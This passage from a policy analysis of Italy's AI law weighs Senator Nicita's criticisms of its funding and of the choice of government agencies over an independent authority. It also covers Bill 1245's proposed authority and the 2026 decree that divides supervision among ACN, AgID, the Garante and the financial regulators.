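Nicita also called for more money. In March he contrasted the €1 billion in the bill with the €100 billion plan President Macron had announced for France. He said the billion came from funds set aside in earlier parliaments and was split among too many purposes. He acknowledged the investments under Italy's EU-funded recovery plan and did not expect a first law to solve the funding problem, but he wanted a signal strong enough to change companies' expectations. In September he told the newspaper Avvenire that the sum showed "how little the government believes in this innovation".

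He was right that the law brought little new money. A clause bars the law from increasing public spending overall, and the billion euros is the most that can be spent on buying stakes in companies, not all of them in AI. The few direct grants that Rosa listed include €300,000 a year, for two years, for AI projects at the foreign ministry.

The comparison with France is much weaker, because Nicita was comparing Italian public money with the €109 billion that Macron announced in February 2025. Most of that was to come from private and foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund Brookfield. Nicita did call it an announced plan, whereas the PD deputies' dossier stated that France had made the money available.

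Butti also cited the billion euros in reply to critics who found the law too vague. He said the money would finance start-ups and innovative projects and bring research closer to business. This is a fair defence of taking public stakes, since they can attract private investors and the state may get its money back, but it does not answer Nicita's point that the funds already existed.

Nicita's own proposals were far smaller than his comparison suggests. He co-signed an amendment to reserve the billion for AI by removing cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications from the list. Another would have created a fund to bring AI research into companies, with €10 million in 2025 and €20 million in each of the next two years. Il diario del lavoro (2025) records that the budget committee opposed an earlier version of this second amendment, which made it inadmissible. An opposition senator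 can hardly find tens of billions through an amendment, but Nicita did not say how much Italy should spend.

He linked the money to digital sovereignty, meaning that Italy should control its data and keep more of the value they create. He deliberately used the governing parties' nationalist vocabulary, telling them that if sovereignty mattered anywhere it was here, because "the data are ours" while digital giants profit from them. But money alone would not necessarily achieve this, since a start-up with public funding may still run on an American company's model and cloud service. Anna Ascani, a PD deputy, argued in the Chamber that only joint investment by all 27 EU countries could produce European models and a European cloud. Nicita did not address that question of scale in his comparison with France.

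Two amendments that he led dealt more specifically with bargaining power and long-term policy. The first would have extended Italy's law on abuse of economic dependence, which protects firms that rely on a stronger business partner. Under the amendment, a platform with built-in AI services could have broken the law by refusing to offer them separately on fair terms where that was technically possible. This would have addressed the bargaining power of large platforms more directly than anything in the AI Act, and cost the state little. The second amendment, from July 2025, would have required the government to present a new AI bill to parliament every year, based on a report about technical and regulatory obstacles. The committees voted it down.

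## Government agencies or an independent authority

Nicita also asked for a single independent authority to enforce the rules, but Law 132/2025 gives most of that work to two government agencies. The law left the agencies' exact powers to a legislative decree, which took effect in October 2026.

### Who supervises what

The cabinet approved a draft of the decree on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament in July as Government Act 421. The explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) divides the work as follows.

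| Body | Status | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Government agency | Approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems |
| ACN | Government agency | Supervises AI systems in general; Italy's contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS | Independent financial regulators | Supervise certain high-risk systems in banking, finance and insurance |
| Garante | Independent authority | Keeps its data protection powers; supervises high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes |
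| AGCOM | Independent authority | Keeps its powers over online services under the EU Digital Services Act |

Annex III lists only two financial uses: credit scoring, which the Bank of Italy supervises, and life and health insurance, which IVASS supervises. CONSOB, the financial markets regulator, therefore has nothing to supervise for now. A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the system. Its core members are the heads of the two agencies and of the government's digital department.

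Suppose that in 2028 a company using CV-sorting software rejects a woman's job application, and she suspects that the software ranks women lower. AgID would probably never have dealt with the software, because the AI Act lets the provider of a recruitment system assess its own compliance, so there is no outside certifier for AgID to monitor.

The applicant could complain to ACN. Under the draft decree, any complaint that is not clearly unfounded can lead to supervisory measures. ACN could demand information, inspect the companies involved and order corrections. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems. For a minor breach, ACN could instead order the company to stop or, if the breach was already over, could publish a statement naming the company.

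If the employer had misused her personal data or left the decision entirely to the program, she could also turn to the Garante. AGCOM would be involved only if the problem lay with the online platform that showed her the job advertisement, and the courts would handle compensation for discrimination. Santucci (2026) reported in *Il Cdm approva la normativa sull'IA. Ecco cosa prevede* that the labour minister, Marina Calderone, had promised that no automated system would be able to decide on hiring or dismissal.

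ACN would also be responsible if the employer were a bank, because the financial regulators cover only the two financial uses. It would be responsible for a ministry too, which raises the question of independence, because an agency under the prime minister would be checking part of the prime minister's government.

### Independence from the government of the day

In his speech of 19 March 2025, Nicita told the Senate that AI issues did not belong to any one political side, according to the Senate's published record. He wanted an independent authority that would protect and guarantee representation for everyone, and would not be an expression of "the government of today or tomorrow". He said Italy needed one after "some software" had been used and nobody knew who was responsible for it.

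He probably meant the Paragon affair, though he did not name the software. About seven weeks earlier, WhatsApp had warned some 90 users, including the Italian news editor Francesco Cancellato, that spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon had targeted them. The government denied that its intelligence agencies had spied on journalists. In June 2025 the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies reported that the agencies had lawfully used the spyware against migrant-rescue activists. It found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato.

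If Nicita meant Paragon, the example does not fit his proposal well. The AI Act does not apply to national security, Law 132/2025 largely exempts the intelligence services, and spyware need not use AI. An authority enforcing these laws could not have investigated the case. The affair does support his more general point, because people who suspect the government of misusing technology have little reason to trust a supervisor that answers to the government.

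Both agencies answer to the government. The prime minister appoints the head of ACN and can remove him, and AgID works under the direction of the prime minister or a delegated minister. The draft decree adds to the government's influence. Under the decree, the prime minister issues the regulation on how ACN carries out inspections, although ACN proposes it. The coordination committee can also give both agencies common directions for their guidance to companies.

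Whether this breaks EU law depends on the kind of AI system. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not require them to be separate from the government, and it lets each country choose one authority or several. In the introduction to Bill 1245, which Nicita co-signed, Basso and colleagues wrote that the Act requires these authorities to be independent, which is only partly right. A government agency can comply if ministers do not interfere in its individual cases. The Act does not forbid Italy from having ACN supervise hiring tools.

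Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes. For these systems, a country must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. EU law requires such a body to act with complete independence and take no instructions from anyone, and protects its members from dismissal except in serious cases. AgID and ACN do not meet these conditions.

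Law 132/2025 preserved the Garante's existing powers but did not name it as the supervisor of these systems, although the European Commission had raised the issue of independence in its opinion on the bill. The draft decree gives the Garante that role. The government therefore accepted the substance of Nicita's argument for the systems where state power over individuals is greatest, but without creating the new authority he wanted. ACN remains responsible for lower-risk systems in the same fields and must cooperate with the Garante on them.

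### The complaint to AGCOM

Nicita has asked an existing independent regulator to act on AI. In the Senate in September 2025, he mentioned a complaint about AI propaganda. It matches one that the PD and the Greens and Left Alliance made to AGCOM in April 2025 about images posted on social media by the League, the party of deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini. Nicita told the Guardian at the time that the images contained almost every category of hate speech and portrayed immigrants and Arabs as criminals. The League replied that its posts were based on real newspaper reports.

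Nicita mentioned no AGCOM decision in his September speech, and the outcome remains unclear, so the case cannot show that independence leads to effective enforcement. AGCOM's powers are also limited. It can receive a complaint under the Digital Services Act, but Facebook, Instagram and X have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator or the European Commission supervises them.

The case does show why Nicita worries about government agencies. In Italy, enforcing the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes would normally fall to ACN. If the League posted a realistic fake video without a label, an agency whose head the prime minister appoints would have to decide whether to fine one of her coalition partners. It might decide fairly, but the opposition would find that hard to believe. Article 74(8) would not help, because it covers only high-risk systems.

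### Too complex to be quick

By September 2025 Nicita was giving a different reason for a single authority. He said the bill's design mixed too many issues together and would not produce quick, effective and binding guidance. Lombardo also wanted independent authorities instead of government agencies, but he did not ask that there be only one.

The applicant's case is simpler than Nicita's criticism suggests, because ACN is clearly responsible for the tool and the Garante for her data. Products are more complicated. If a lift contains an AI safety system, ACN and the authority for lift safety must investigate together. If they disagree about who is responsible, the industry ministry calls a meeting to settle it.

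Much of this complexity comes from the AI Act, which relies on existing product safety authorities and normally has financial regulators supervise banks' high-risk systems. It allows exceptions, so Italy could have concentrated more of the work in one body. But a new authority would still have had to share with the Garante any case involving personal data.

Nicita has a stronger case on guidance. Under the draft decree, the agencies issue guidelines, recommendations and good practices for companies, none of which are binding. AgID and the financial regulators can also adopt implementing rules within their fields. A new authority could perhaps have acted faster, but only the EU Court of Justice can give companies a final answer on what the AI Act means.

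On the day he called for simpler governance, Nicita also defended four amendments that would have added the ministers of labour, culture, education and defence to a government committee. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale (1146-B) Emendamenti* (2025) lists Basso as first signatory of the amendments, numbered 19.2 to 19.5, and Nicita as a co-signatory. Nicita argued that AI affects every area of government and that each ministry has something specific to contribute. The Senate rejected the first part of 19.2, and the other three amendments fell as a result.

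This is not quite a contradiction, because the ministers' committee coordinates public research bodies and foundations working on AI and is separate from the committee that links AgID and ACN. Adding four ministers to the first committee would not have delayed the rejected applicant's complaint. The labour minister's absence was also odd, since the law has its own rules on AI at work. But more ministers would have slowed decisions, and Nicita did not explain why the government could not instead consult them when their subjects came up.

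Amendment 19.9, which revived Nicita's July proposal for an annual AI bill, fits his call for independence less well. The same committee would have written the yearly report, and the government would have had 60 days to follow it with a bill. Italy's annual competition law draws on recommendations from the independent competition authority, but under this amendment ministers would have reported to their own government. The Senate rejected this amendment too.

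### The authority in Bill 1245

Bill 1245, which Basso and colleagues presented on 25 September 2024, would have created an independent authority in Genoa, run by a president and two members. The three would have been chosen by lot from candidates who answered a public call. After cabinet approval, the President of the Republic would have appointed them for a single five-year term. The bill excluded anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years or had ever sat on the board of another independent authority. Both rules would have excluded Nicita, a senator and former AGCOM commissioner.

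A draw makes it harder for a government to pick loyal members, but it does not guarantee that everyone is represented, as Nicita asked in March. Parliament elects the members of the Garante and most of AGCOM's, which gives the opposition some influence. Under Bill 1245, the opposition would have had no influence over appointments, and the draw could have produced three people with similar views. The bill also did not specify who would check the candidates' competence before the draw. It protected the board better against dismissal, because the government could have removed it only for failing to function, and only if two thirds of the members of the relevant parliamentary committees agreed.

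The authority would have combined AgID's role in certification with ACN's supervision of AI systems. It could have inspected companies, ordered them to stop unlawful practices, taken urgent temporary measures and imposed fines. It could also have created a national register of the algorithms that public bodies use. The existing authorities would have had to cooperate with the new one, which would have been the single contact point for citizens and companies. The rejected applicant would therefore not have needed to know which body to approach first.

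The bill provided for an initial staff of 50, with up to 30 officials on loan from other public bodies until those posts were filled. It put the cost at €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year from 2026. A levy of 0.035% on the turnover of larger online service providers would have covered this. To raise €15 million, those companies would have needed a combined turnover of about €43 billion. The bill did not specify whether sales outside Italy counted.

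Its definition of AI also needed correcting, because it closely followed the Commission's 2021 proposal instead of the final AI Act, which had entered into force almost two months earlier. The authority would have had one definition for its national powers and another for its duties under EU law.

### The case for the agencies and the 2026 decree

The best argument for the agencies is that they already do related work. AgID sets technical rules for public digital services, and ACN supervises companies' cybersecurity. Both existed when the EU deadline for naming authorities arrived in August 2025, whereas a new authority would first have had to appoint a board, write its rules and recruit staff. ACN's experience is especially useful for AI in electricity, water and other critical infrastructure, where an attack could threaten national security. The draft decree gives ACN the national register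 of high-risk systems in these sectors. Ministers must also answer to parliament for an agency's failures, which they need not do for an independent authority.

Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary in the prime minister's office who presented the draft, said Italy was the first country with a comprehensive national framework for AI. He also said the decrees resulted from "constant dialogue" with the EU (Briotti 2026, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*). That dialogue may help explain the Garante's new role, but it does not show that the Commission approved of the rest.

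The argument that existing agencies could start sooner is now much weaker. The government asked parliament to treat the draft as urgent, and sent it before the Garante, ACN and AgID had given their opinions. According to noze's *AG 421*, a post on a company blog, the Chamber's committees held hearings in July and had until 16 August to give a non-binding opinion. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, the government adopted the decree on 7 October 2026 as Legislative Decree 179, and it entered into force on 23 October. That was nearly fifteen months after the EU deadline for naming authorities. A new authority might not have been ready sooner, but using existing agencies saved less time than it had seemed likely to.

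No statement by Nicita on the decree is known, but Numerico (2026), a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, made criticisms close to his at the hearings. In *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421*, she objected that the agencies would have to check the same government that decides who runs them. She expected the division of work to cause delays and lawsuits, and would have preferred one autonomous body that consulted the others.

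Numerico overstated two points. The AI Act does not require a single autonomous agency, and AgID's powers over certifiers overlap less with ACN's than she suggested. Her objection about money is stronger. The draft requires public bodies to carry out its tasks with the staff and funds they already have, while Article 70 of the Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate resources. The draft avoids the €15 million a year that Bill 1245 would have cost, but this is a real saving only if ACN can spare enough specialists from its cybersecurity work to examine AI systems properly.
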